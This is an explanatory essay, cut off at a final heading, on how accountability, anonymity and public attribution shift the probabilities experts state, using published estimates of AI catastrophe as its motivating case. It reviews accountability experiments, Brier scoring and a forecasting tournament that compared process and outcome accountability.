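# How accountability, anonymity and public attribution change the probabilities experts state

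## Why a stated probability may differ from a private belief

Experts put probabilities on recessions, wars, elections and the dangers of new technology, and other people use those numbers to decide what to worry about. The probability an expert states in public may differ from the one they would act on privately, depending on who will see it and whether they will have to defend it or put their name to it. Meteorologists, psychologists and economists have studied this for decades, mostly on subjects far from artificial intelligence.

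In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the estimate that followed: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The figure soon reached general news, in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Readers who see it there want to know what Hubinger believes, but they have only a number he chose to publish under his own name, where colleagues, competitors and journalists could read it. The number may well match his private belief, but nobody can tell that from the post.

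People rely on experts' stated views when forming their own. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had long been more anxious about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. Treating other people's views as evidence is sensible, provided they state roughly what they believe.

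An expert's *private belief* is the probability the expert would act on if nobody else learned it. The *stated probability* is the number the expert gives to a survey, panel, client or audience. Weather forecasters call a gap between the two hedging, although in everyday English the word means avoiding commitment. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, quote a definition from papers Allan Murphy published in 1967 (with Edward Epstein) and 1978, which say hedging occurs "whenever a forecaster's judgment and forecast differ". For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 50% chance but issues a forecast of 20% has hedged. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, later distinguished consistency, the match between judgment and forecast, from quality, the match between forecast and outcome, and a forecast can have either one without the other.

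Private belief is hard to study because nobody can observe it directly. A researcher who promises secrecy probably gets closer to it than a journalist does, but still gets only an answer to a question rather than a decision with something at stake.

### Thinking, believing and reporting

Suppose an expert would put the chance of some disaster at 10% if left to herself, but she tells a committee that it is 5%. She may have expected hard questions, gone back to the evidence and found a mistake in her reasoning. Or she may have spent a month among people who thought the chance was about 5%, and come to agree without learning anything new. Or she may still believe 10% and have said 5% to avoid an argument.

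The committee hears 5% in all three cases but should treat it differently in each. If the expert found a mistake, 5% is the better estimate, and the prospect of an audience helped her reach it. If she absorbed the opinion around her, 5% is her sincere belief, but treating it as independent support for the committee's view counts one opinion twice. Her stated probability differs from her private belief only if she still believes 10%, and only then could a confidential interview be expected to recover that original figure. An audience can thus change how hard an expert thinks, what she believes and what she reports, and evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about the others.

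*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) builds a psychological model around much the same distinction, assuming that people prefer to save mental effort. Someone who knows what the audience thinks, and has not yet taken a position, will tend to adopt the audience's view because that is easy and safe. Someone who doesn't know the audience's view has to anticipate objections from several sides. Someone who has already taken a position will spend the effort on defending it. The model allows for mixtures, including people who move their public position towards an audience's view and also incorporate that view into their private position. This possibility makes it harder to correct published probabilities by adding back whatever social pressure removed, since some of the pressure may have changed the belief itself.

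Changing what people report is also easier than improving their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, illustrate this with three intelligence analysts who must say which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. All three are equally good at telling the guilty from the innocent, but they require different amounts of evidence before accusing a country. One would rather miss several weapons programmes than accuse an innocent country, another accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the third weighs the two errors equally. Pressure from superiors can easily change how much evidence an analyst requires. Unless it also changes how the analysts handle information, or what information they get, it only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Similarly, a forecaster who learns that her employer punishes missed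 disasters can raise every probability she gives without understanding disasters any better.

### Who answers to whom

*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone, with possible consequences. It takes many forms, which Tetlock and Mellers distinguish by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under what ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing.

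Each part can vary independently. An analyst may answer to a colleague or a superior, who may be friendly or adversarial and whose opinion the analyst may or may not know beforehand. The superior may ask how the analyst reached the judgment (*process accountability*) or how accurate it proved to be (*outcome accountability*). By contrast, a researcher who posts a probability of catastrophe on a social network answers to an audience whose opinions are mixed and partly known. The researcher is answerable for a bare number, with no agreed rules about what counts as a good defence. The consequences are informal and come long before anyone knows the outcome.

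Accountability involves many factors, so increasing it is unlikely to have a single effect. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that most forms of it do not improve judgment. Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which accountability improved people's probability estimates and others in which it made people cling to failing investments. Even a demand for accuracy can push forecasters towards the consensus, because an employer will hesitate to dismiss everyone for the same mistake.

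### Degrees of anonymity

It is more useful to ask from whom an expert's identity is hidden than to ask only whether the answer is anonymous. The organiser of a survey, the other members of a panel and the public may each know or not know who gave which answer.

In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues promised one group of participants nearly complete anonymity. They told the group that nobody could trace their answers to them, that researchers at another institution would handle the data, and that they should mark their pages with a five-digit number of their own choosing. Most surveys of experts promise less. When an answer is *confidential*, the organiser may know who gave it but does not disclose the name. Under *panel anonymity*, the members of a panel see each other's answers but not who gave them. This is a standard feature of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same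 questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading what the others wrote.

Some procedures combine anonymity with accountability. One example is Cooke's classical model, which combines experts' estimates and gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. According to the article on it in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the organisers publish the experts' names and affiliations but not which expert gave which answer. They keep a record of who gave each answer so that whoever commissioned the study can have it reviewed. This is meant to encourage candour towards the public without letting experts escape scrutiny completely.

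*Public attribution*, at the far end, means publishing an answer with its author's name, as with Hubinger's post. Public attribution and accountability can each occur without the other. An organiser can score a confidential forecaster every week and send back the results, while a signed estimate may never be seriously questioned. Studies do not always separate the two. The accountable participants in the 1989 experiment both signed their names and expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation, so a difference between them and the anonymous group could not show which of the two mattered.

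### How to score a probability

Once outcomes are known, researchers can at least check whether an audience made forecasts better or worse. One check is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950) published an early check of this kind on 85 forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It rained more often when the forecaster gave rain a higher chance, but only about half the time after forecasts of 80% or more.

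Calibration is not enough, however. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which days will be wet. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, therefore proposed a score that also gives credit for telling one day from another. In the version now usual for yes-or-no events, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

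Take two forecasters who give 70% and 95% for the same event:

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |

The bolder forecaster does a little better if the event happens and far worse if it does not. Brier chose the squared error because he worried that forecasters would play the scoring system and forecast "something other than what he thinks will occur". Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*. Her expected score is

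*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what she states, and the squared gap between statement and belief is smallest when *p* equals *q*. She therefore does best, on average, by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. If she believes 70%, she can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.2725 by stating 95%.

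Scoring favors honest forecasts only on average. If the forecaster's belief of 70% is right, stating 95% has a 70% chance of scoring better than stating 70% on a single event, because the higher forecast scores better if the event happens. Over ten independent events of the same kind, the chance that exaggeration scores better overall falls to about 15%. Scoring therefore discourages exaggeration among people who make many forecasts and care about their average, but does so much less for someone whom the public will remember for one major forecast.

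### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe, which people in the field informally call *p(doom)*, lacks even that discipline. If AI does cause human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If ten years pass without it, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 2% gets 0.0004. Both scores are excellent, although the two probabilities might have justified very different policies. Forecasters also have no series of similar events over which to average their scores, and they don't get the feedback that helps elsewhere. Tetlock and Mellers point to evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration.

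Some of the difficulties that Tetlock and Mellers list for political forecasts apply especially to forecasts of AI catastrophe. A warning may prompt precautions that prevent the disaster, and then look foolish. A forecaster may also defend a high number as the right mistake to make, arguing that underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it. This gives her a respectable motive to state a higher probability than she believes. Forecasters may even disagree about what would count as the event. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

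Shendruk concludes from the absence of data that p(doom) is a hunch backed by the expert's reputation. She seems right about reputation. Nobody can check the forecast in time, so the expert's standing depends on how the number sounds to colleagues and the public today. Its precision may also matter. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* cites research finding that readers can take a precise figure as a sign of expertise, unless they think the precision is unwarranted. But a hunch can be a sincere report of what someone thinks. Shendruk objects to the forecast's quality, in Murphy's sense, which leaves open whether the number is consistent with the expert's belief.

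An expert's private belief may also be vague. Scribner quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate himself, as saying that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If an expert's belief is a gut feeling somewhere between 5% and 20%, she can say 5% to one audience and 20% to another without lying. She may practise *reputational hedging*, choosing a number that limits the damage to her reputation whatever happens, and hardly notice.

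Research on how audiences affect forecasts mainly concerns four outcomes. *Effort* is how much and how carefully experts think before they answer. *Extremity* means either the distance of a forecast from the consensus or the distance of a probability from 50%. These two measures can conflict. If most colleagues say 1%, an answer of 10% is further from the consensus but closer to 50%. *Conformity* is the shift of a stated judgment towards the view of an audience or group. *Accuracy* is how well forecasts match what happened, measured by calibration or the Brier score. For AI catastrophe, only accuracy cannot be measured in time to be useful.

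## Laboratory experiments on expecting to justify a judgment

Psychologists usually study accountability by telling some participants that they will have to explain their answers to somebody and promising the others that their answers will be anonymous. They assign participants to these groups at random, so a difference between the groups' answers should come from the instructions. Researchers can also vary what participants know about the audience's opinions, and whether they learn about the audience before they see the evidence or after they have formed an impression. Participants answer before any conversation takes place, so any effect on their answers comes from expecting objections rather than hearing them.

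### Conformity, self-criticism and self-defence

In their 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons, the death penalty, and tuition fees at the University of California. Except for an anonymous group, participants expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some heard nothing about this person's politics, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. About half of the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each policy before marking their position on scales from 1 to 7, and the rest marked their position first. Everyone knew from the outset whether they would have to defend their opinions.

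Two coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, which means how many distinct considerations a person takes into account and how well the person connects them. Someone who calls the death penalty barbaric and leaves it there scores 1. Someone who thinks that some crimes deserve death but worries about executing the innocent scores 3, and someone who works out when each of these considerations should win scores 5. These were the averages over the four policies, with higher positions meaning more liberal ones:

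| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who did not know their partner's views and wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. This is the search for objections that the researchers' model predicts, which they call *preemptive self-criticism*. The difference from the anonymous group is statistically significant, but 2.05 is still a low score. Under this coding system, a 2 can mean little more than a few qualifiers or an admission of uncertainty.

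People who knew their partner's views shifted toward them, with the average position rising from 4.80 to 5.49 when the partner was liberal and falling to 4.37 when the partner was conservative. The participants were mostly liberal, and the researchers suspect that the general mood made them less willing to move to the right.

Only people who spent time thinking and writing before they answered shifted towards their partner. Those who answered straight away hardly moved (4.71 and 4.67, against 4.64 for the anonymous group). This conflicts with the model, which treats conformity as a shortcut that saves thought and so implies that both groups should have conformed equally. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the people who shifted had tried to see the policies from their partner's point of view and had adopted part of it. If so, giving an expert more time to prepare for a known audience could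 make the expert more conformist.

The third response, *defensive bolstering*, appeared among people who had already marked a position. Accountability made their thoughts simpler whatever the partner's views, although the drop was only borderline significant for a conservative partner. When the partner's views were unknown, average complexity was 2.05 for accountable people who wrote their thoughts first and 1.39 for those who marked a position first. Taking a position did not have this effect on its own, since anonymous people wrote equally complex thoughts whether or not they had already taken one. People seem to stop looking for weaknesses in a view once they have stated it and expect to be questioned about it. Tetlock told Beck that this makes them more extreme and more rigid. A committee that wants to hear an expert's doubts would do well to ask for them before it asks for a number.

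### When harder thinking improves a prediction

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used predictions that could be marked right or wrong, unlike opinions about the death penalty. Measuring accuracy matters because a complex argument may still be a bad one. Participants read a real person's answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire, predicted that person's answers to 16 other items, and said how confident they were. One group was anonymous. A second learned before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned it afterwards.

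The people who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions and predicted more accurately, and their confidence better matched their performance. They did better on these measures than both the people who learned of the interview only after reading and the anonymous group. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, reports that timing also mattered in an experiment about a murder trial. Accountability made people less inclined to fit the evidence to a theory only if they learned they would be held accountable before they saw the evidence.

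Later experiments support the result for confidence better than the result for accuracy. In Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, 112 people made predictions like those clinicians make. Accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to make judgments from several cues and required them to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. In two experiments with different tasks, this requirement changed neither how accurate the judgments were nor how people made them.

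Harder thinking can make predictions worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, studied the *dilution effect*, the tendency of irrelevant facts to weaken the conclusion people draw from relevant ones. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student, Robert, and the likelihood that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Some participants received only relevant facts, such as that Robert studied either 31 or 3 hours a week. Others also learned that Robert was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged each of these extra facts useless for the prediction. Two further groups received extra relevant facts, which supported either the same conclusion as the first facts or the opposite one.

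The researchers told everyone that the information might not be useful. Anyone who thought so could simply predict the university's average grade, 3.0, or mark the middle of the 11-point scale for David. The extremity of a prediction here means its distance from that average or midpoint:

| Facts received | Grades, anonymous | Grades, accountable | Abuse, anonymous | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
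| Relevant only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Relevant plus irrelevant | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Relevant plus contrary | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Relevant plus supporting | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Adding irrelevant facts to the relevant ones made grade predictions 45% less extreme among anonymous participants and 82% less extreme among those who expected an interview. For abuse predictions, the figures were 38% and 82%. With the irrelevant facts included, participants who expected an interview treated a student who studied 31 hours a week almost like one they knew nothing about.

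In their written thoughts, one participant inferred from Robert's habit of not dating anyone for more than two months that he was emotionally unstable and would do badly. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. A third decided that occasional sport meant high energy and therefore good grades. They were thinking hard about uninformative details. Tetlock and Boettger point out that the same complex thinking had reduced overconfidence in the personality task, where people were initially too sure of themselves. In the grades task, it produced a form of underconfidence.

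These participants may have reasonably assumed that the facts a researcher gave them mattered, because people in ordinary conversation seldom mention things that have nothing to do with the subject. Tetlock and Boettger take this objection seriously and do not claim to have settled it. But even if the assumption was reasonable, it does not make the predictions more useful to anyone who relies on them. Experts on disputed questions also receive many arguments that somebody thought worth mentioning. An expert who expects questions about all of them may give weight to the bad ones because she has prepared an answer to each.

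### Changed thinking or changed answers

The experimenters tried several ways of telling changed thinking from a merely safer answer.

In the policy experiment, Tetlock and colleagues promised all participants that their written thoughts would stay confidential and only their positions would go to the partner. The thoughts were therefore the researchers' closest measure of private belief, and they shifted too. People who expected a liberal partner wrote more liberal thoughts on each policy than the anonymous group (2.00 against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the partner's effect on the stated positions shrank but did not disappear. The simplest interpretation is that some people came to agree with the partner's view while writing, and some adjusted their answers further.

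It is hard to say how much of the change was sincere and how much was performance. Counting thoughts is a crude way to measure what someone believes, so part of the remaining effect may be sincere change that the count missed. But people about to have a conversation may use a private sheet of paper to rehearse it, in which case the thoughts they write down are partly a performance.

Tetlock and Boettger tested more cleanly whether expecting an interview merely makes people cautious, which would moderate their predictions whatever they had read. People who expected an interview were no more moderate than the anonymous group when they had only relevant facts. With further supporting facts they were more extreme, at 3.65 points from the middle of the abuse scale, against 2.65 for the anonymous group. Caution alone cannot explain this pattern, but closer attention to all the information can.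 The evidence that complex thinking was the cause is weaker. In the groups with irrelevant facts, accountability had a correlation of −0.36 with the extremity of the grade predictions. Controlling for complexity weakened this to −0.21, which was no longer statistically significant but still not negligible.

The timing result in the personality experiment supports the same conclusion. People who learn about an interview after reading the evidence can still change their answers to suit the interviewer, but it is too late for them to read the evidence with the interview in mind. Early warning helped more than late warning, so at least part of the benefit probably came from how people took in the evidence.

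A more direct test would be to cancel the conversation and ask participants again anonymously. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move toward their audience's view and return to their own when the audience leaves. Neither of the 1989 experiments included a second, anonymous measurement, so nobody knows how much of the conformity would have lasted.

### Conditions for better thinking

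In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and identified when accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must also not know the audience's views, and must expect it to be reasonably well informed, to be interested in accuracy and in how they reached the judgment, and to have a legitimate reason to ask.

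The first two conditions follow from the results above. People who have already taken a position defend it, and people who know what the audience thinks can move towards that view. The audience's interest in accuracy matters because a careful argument does little for an audience that wants something else, such as loyalty or reassurance. The audience's knowledge matters too, because speakers have little reason to look for weaknesses in an argument if their listeners cannot recognise them.

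The case for asking people about their method is that they have more control over how they reach a judgment than over how events turn out. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describe a proposed explanation based on stress, in which people who expect to be safe if they follow a defensible procedure can think more flexibly than people who fear punishment for a bad result.

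Beck quotes the review's warning that people who sense an illegitimate attempt to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or disengage from the task. Tetlock added in the interview that people need to respect the audience. An expert who thinks a hostile journalist is ignorant or dishonest may prepare for the journalist's questions without examining her own opinion.

These conditions concern how people think, and the dilution experiment shows why meeting them does not guarantee a better judgment. Its accountable participants knew about the interview before they saw any evidence. The interviewers had not stated a view about Robert or David and wanted to learn what information people use. This setup is close to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, but the predictions still got worse because participants did not recognise that some of the information was worthless.

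### Later evidence from reviews and workplaces

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. This supports the claim that accountability makes people think harder, since harder thinking usually takes more time, but it is little evidence that they decide better. Hall (2015) reviewed research since the late 1990s and found that accountability has both useful and harmful effects.

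Like most reviews of this kind, the 2019 review by Aleksovska and colleagues covers only published work. They searched for publications that used the words "accountability" and "experiment", read 594 articles in full and kept 211. Researchers who find that accountability had no effect have more trouble publishing, so the literature probably makes accountability's effects look more dependable than they are.

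Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied professionals making predictions in their own field. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They first gave a private judgment of each one, then received consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to justify their predictions. Brown varied how informative the research was and estimated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own judgment.

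Accountability widened the differences between departments. When they expected to justify themselves, research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers, relied more on the research, while creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, relied on it less. They all received the same request, but each group had its own bosses in mind. Brown warns that accountability may therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree. People again conformed to a known audience, but here they did so in their method. A panel of economists, engineers and philosophers who must all justify a probability might diverge for the same reason, each giving the kind of argument that is respected in their own field.

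Two of Brown's other results differ from those of the student experiments. When the research was uninformative, accountable staff relied more on their own judgment. They seem to have recognised poor evidence better than the students who found meaning in Robert's tennis, perhaps because they knew what good consumer research looks like. But accountability also raised their confidence, whether or not their predictions were accurate. In the grades task it had lowered confidence, and in the personality task it had brought confidence closer to performance. Accountability may have made the advertising staff more confident because they had already given a judgment of every advertisement and so had something to defend. Brown's anonymous participants had also given these judgments, but the policy experiment suggests that it takes both a position and an audience to make people defensive.

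The largest test took place during a company's annual performance reviews. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), published in *Psychological Science* in July, covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees. In preregistered analyses, the researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap between the ratings of white employees and those of racial minorities. They doubt that the result occurred because the sample was too small or because managers ignored the accountability message. In a separate online experiment, similar wording did change people's decisions about hypothetical cases.

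The result is important here because it differed between the two settings. The online experiment alone would have been another positive finding. The result applies less directly to forecasts, because the outcome was a gap between groups of employees, and managers may have thought harder about each rating without changing that gap. Managers in a real company already answer to superiors and to the people they rate, so an extra message may add little. The same message is a large change for an anonymous online volunteer, who starts with almost no accountability. Experts who have worked in public for years are more like the managers.

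### Students, strangers and careers

These experiments are a poor model of the pressure experts face over a career, because a student who expects a short interview with a stranger risks almost nothing, while an expert may lose clients, colleagues or a job. The students did care to some extent. In the policy experiment, accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.11 in the anonymous group, although they also enjoyed the experiment more.

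Researchers have also tested professionals. Besides Brown's advertising staff, the studies in the 2019 review include many on auditors, whose jobs consist largely of judgments that others may challenge. Some results differ from those of the student experiments, as Brown's findings on confidence show, but they do not suggest that professional experience makes people indifferent to an audience.

The experiments separate conditions that usually occur together in working life, so one can ask which of them a given expert faces. They were not meant to measure how strongly a career influences an expert. Many experts know what their employers and colleagues think, and many have published a position. The students conformed under the first condition and held to their positions under the second, and higher stakes seem as likely to strengthen these reactions as to remove them. Tetlock and colleagues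 cite a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw that varied job security directly. The decision makers most likely to put more resources into a failing policy were those with insecure positions who had to answer to a sceptical board.

The objection is more serious for the favourable results. Patil and colleagues point out that most experiments on justifying a procedure deliberately don't tell participants what the evaluators would count as a good one. People in organisations can generally learn this from rules and habits. An analyst who knows which method her superiors accept can use it without thinking further, even if it is a bad method. The experiments therefore create an uncertainty that makes people think broadly but that many workplaces remove.

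The wording of the instructions may matter too. Patil and colleagues describe how a word or two can turn a polite or curious request for an explanation into a demand or an accusation. Participants in many of the experiments heard that researchers wanted to interview them about how they had made their judgments, which may have made them feel like valued contributors. A forecaster facing a parliamentary inquiry is unlikely to feel that way. Tetlock told Beck that there is a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world, partly because public figures answer to several audiences at once and try to influence them in return.

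Most of the laboratory tasks also had little to do with forecasting. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) notes that earlier comparisons of different kinds of accountability largely used stable tasks, such as judging other people's attitudes or negotiating agreements, in which chance had little effect on whether a choice turned out well. The accuracy of a forecast about a war or recession depends on luck as well as skill, so experts have to learn from results that don't reliably show how well they reasoned.

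## A ten-month forecasting tournament with different kinds of accountability

Psychologists who compared process and outcome accountability in the laboratory mostly came to prefer process accountability. In an influential experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants estimated how likely other people were to hold certain attitudes. According to the 2014 review by Patil and colleagues, one group expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, while another could earn a bonus for accuracy but would not have to talk to anyone. The group expecting the interview gave better-calibrated probabilities. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, add that people held accountable for their process also used irrelevant information more often.

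Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested two reasons for their result. The stress of answering for outcomes they only partly control may impair people's thinking. A demand for accuracy also gives no guidance on how to achieve it, "somewhat like simply shouting 'get a hit' to the batter". In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga doubts both explanations. Sluga found only one study that had measured stress, and stress levels in it were similar under the two kinds of accountability. Process instructions in most experiments also give very little guidance.

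De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Their participants predicted the popularity of imaginary phones from features such as colour and shape, and learned the right answer as they went along. In one version, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, so people could work out how much each one mattered, and the process-accountable group predicted more accurately. In the other version, the features did not simply add up, and remembering similar phones helped more. The two groups then did about equally well, according to Sluga and to Hoffmann and colleagues, although the 2014 review reports an advantage for outcome accountability.

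Even the advantage on the simpler task may be small. When Sluga repeated the phone experiment with students from the same pool, the effect was about half as large and the statistical evidence much weaker. Confidence was about equally well calibrated in both groups, unlike in the 1996 experiment. Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock also objected, in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, that nearly all of the earlier experiments lasted a single session and used problems whose answers the experimenters already knew. Those experiments could not show how accountability affects people who spend months forecasting wars and elections.

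### How the tournament worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a competition in which five research teams forecast world events. Chang and colleagues belonged to one team and ran their experiment in the competition's fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June. Forecasters could answer as many questions as they liked, explain their answers in writing, and change their probabilities until a question closed.

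The main experiment had 1,850 volunteers from sources such as professional societies, research centres and science blogs, and 94% had a university degree. Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. It taught them to begin with comparison classes (for example, how often leaders in a given position have fallen from power), look for statistical models, revise forecasts over time, and review their mistakes. The political half of the course covered the aims and constraints of powerful actors, the rules of institutions, pressure from popular movements, and the limits of prediction.

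The researchers then randomly assigned about 600 people to each of three kinds of accountability. About a third of each group worked alone and the rest worked in teams.

Forecasters in the outcome group knew they would be judged only on accuracy, however they achieved it. They received a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked.

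The researchers told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and that bad luck on a question could not lower their score. Half of the process score, which ran from 0 to 100, came from four things forecasters did on the website: how often they updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their explanations, how many news stories they opened, and how many substantial comments they wrote. The researchers chose these behaviours because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. Forecasters knew how the researchers had arrived at this half of the score but not which behaviours it counted.

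The other half of the process score came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the explanations from one to five. They judged how useful each explanation was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the guidelines, without seeing who had written it or what probability it supported. On average, about eleven forecasters rated each explanation. For the first three months, members of the process group received examples of good explanations instead of ratings of their own explanations.

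A third group had *hybrid accountability*, which gave equal weight to accuracy and process. These forecasters received both kinds of feedback.

### Differences in accuracy

To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged all the forecasts in a group each day and scored the average. Their Brier scores use the original scale from 0 to 2, on which someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5:

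| Group | Training | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 90 minutes | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 90 minutes | 0.297 |
| Process | 90 minutes | 0.330 |
| Outcome | None | 0.269 |
| Outcome, separate website | 15 minutes | 0.282 |
| No accountability, separate website | None | 0.411 |

Scores varied much more between easy and hard questions than between groups, but the groups faced the same questions, so the researchers could compare the groups question by question. The outcome group beat the process group by 0.053, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.08. The hybrid group beat the process group by 0.033, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.06. These intervals are calculated as if the questions were independent, but some concerned the same crises, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

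The difference between the last two rows is bigger, at 0.129, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.18. It is the basis for the claim that accountable forecasters do better than unaccountable ones, but it is harder to interpret. The people on the separate website had come through media coverage of the tournament and faced fewer entry requirements. According to one passage of the article, the organisers randomly divided them between outcome accountability and no accountability, but according to another, assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. The unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback. The lack of training may not explain much of the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters in the main experiment did about as well without it, but the lack of feedback might explain a lot. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence about which kind of accountability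 works better than about whether accountability works at all.

The advantage of outcome accountability was smaller for individuals than for group averages. A typical process-accountable forecaster scored only 0.018 worse than an outcome-accountable one, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Boldness may partly explain why the advantage was larger for group averages. An average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, so a group whose members state bolder probabilities can have a better average even if its members are no better individually.

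The process group also lost more people, with about 80% of its members staying to the end compared with 85% of the outcome group. If the less committed forecasters were the ones who left, the remaining process group was slightly more select, and the comparison understates the benefit of outcome accountability. But the process group may equally have lost good forecasters who disliked being marked on their explanations.

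### Adapting over the season

Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first and hold forecasters back later, because guidelines save people from common mistakes early on. But individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the earliest questions, and the outcome group then became more accurate than the process group. By the end of the season, the estimated gap was about 0.04 on the Brier scale. The hybrid group was about as accurate as the outcome group throughout.

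The researchers call this *adaptive performance*, the ability to adjust to a changing and uncertain task. The changes came from ordinary world events, and questions opened and closed throughout the year. The researchers did not introduce a change at a set date to see who would notice. The growing gap is consistent with faster learning by people held accountable for results, but it does not show what they learned.

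Evidence that the gap between the group averages grew is less consistent. On the Brier score, the outcome group's lead over the process group grew only a little from early to late questions, and its lead over the hybrid group did not grow at all. Both leads grew clearly on another measure, the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, but that measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average error of 0.42 if she says 70% and only 0.30 if she says 100%. The growth on this measure may therefore partly reflect more extreme forecasts from the outcome group. Because its members received Brier scores, which penalise unwarranted extremity, they had reason to give more extreme forecasts only when they had grounds for them.

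It is also puzzling that the process group did worse, because across all three groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, and the process group had the strongest incentive to use them. Perhaps the guidelines help people who apply them where they fit, while a monthly score encourages people to apply them everywhere. For example, someone who knows that raters will look for a comparison class can supply one even when it fits the case poorly.

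### Persuading other forecasters

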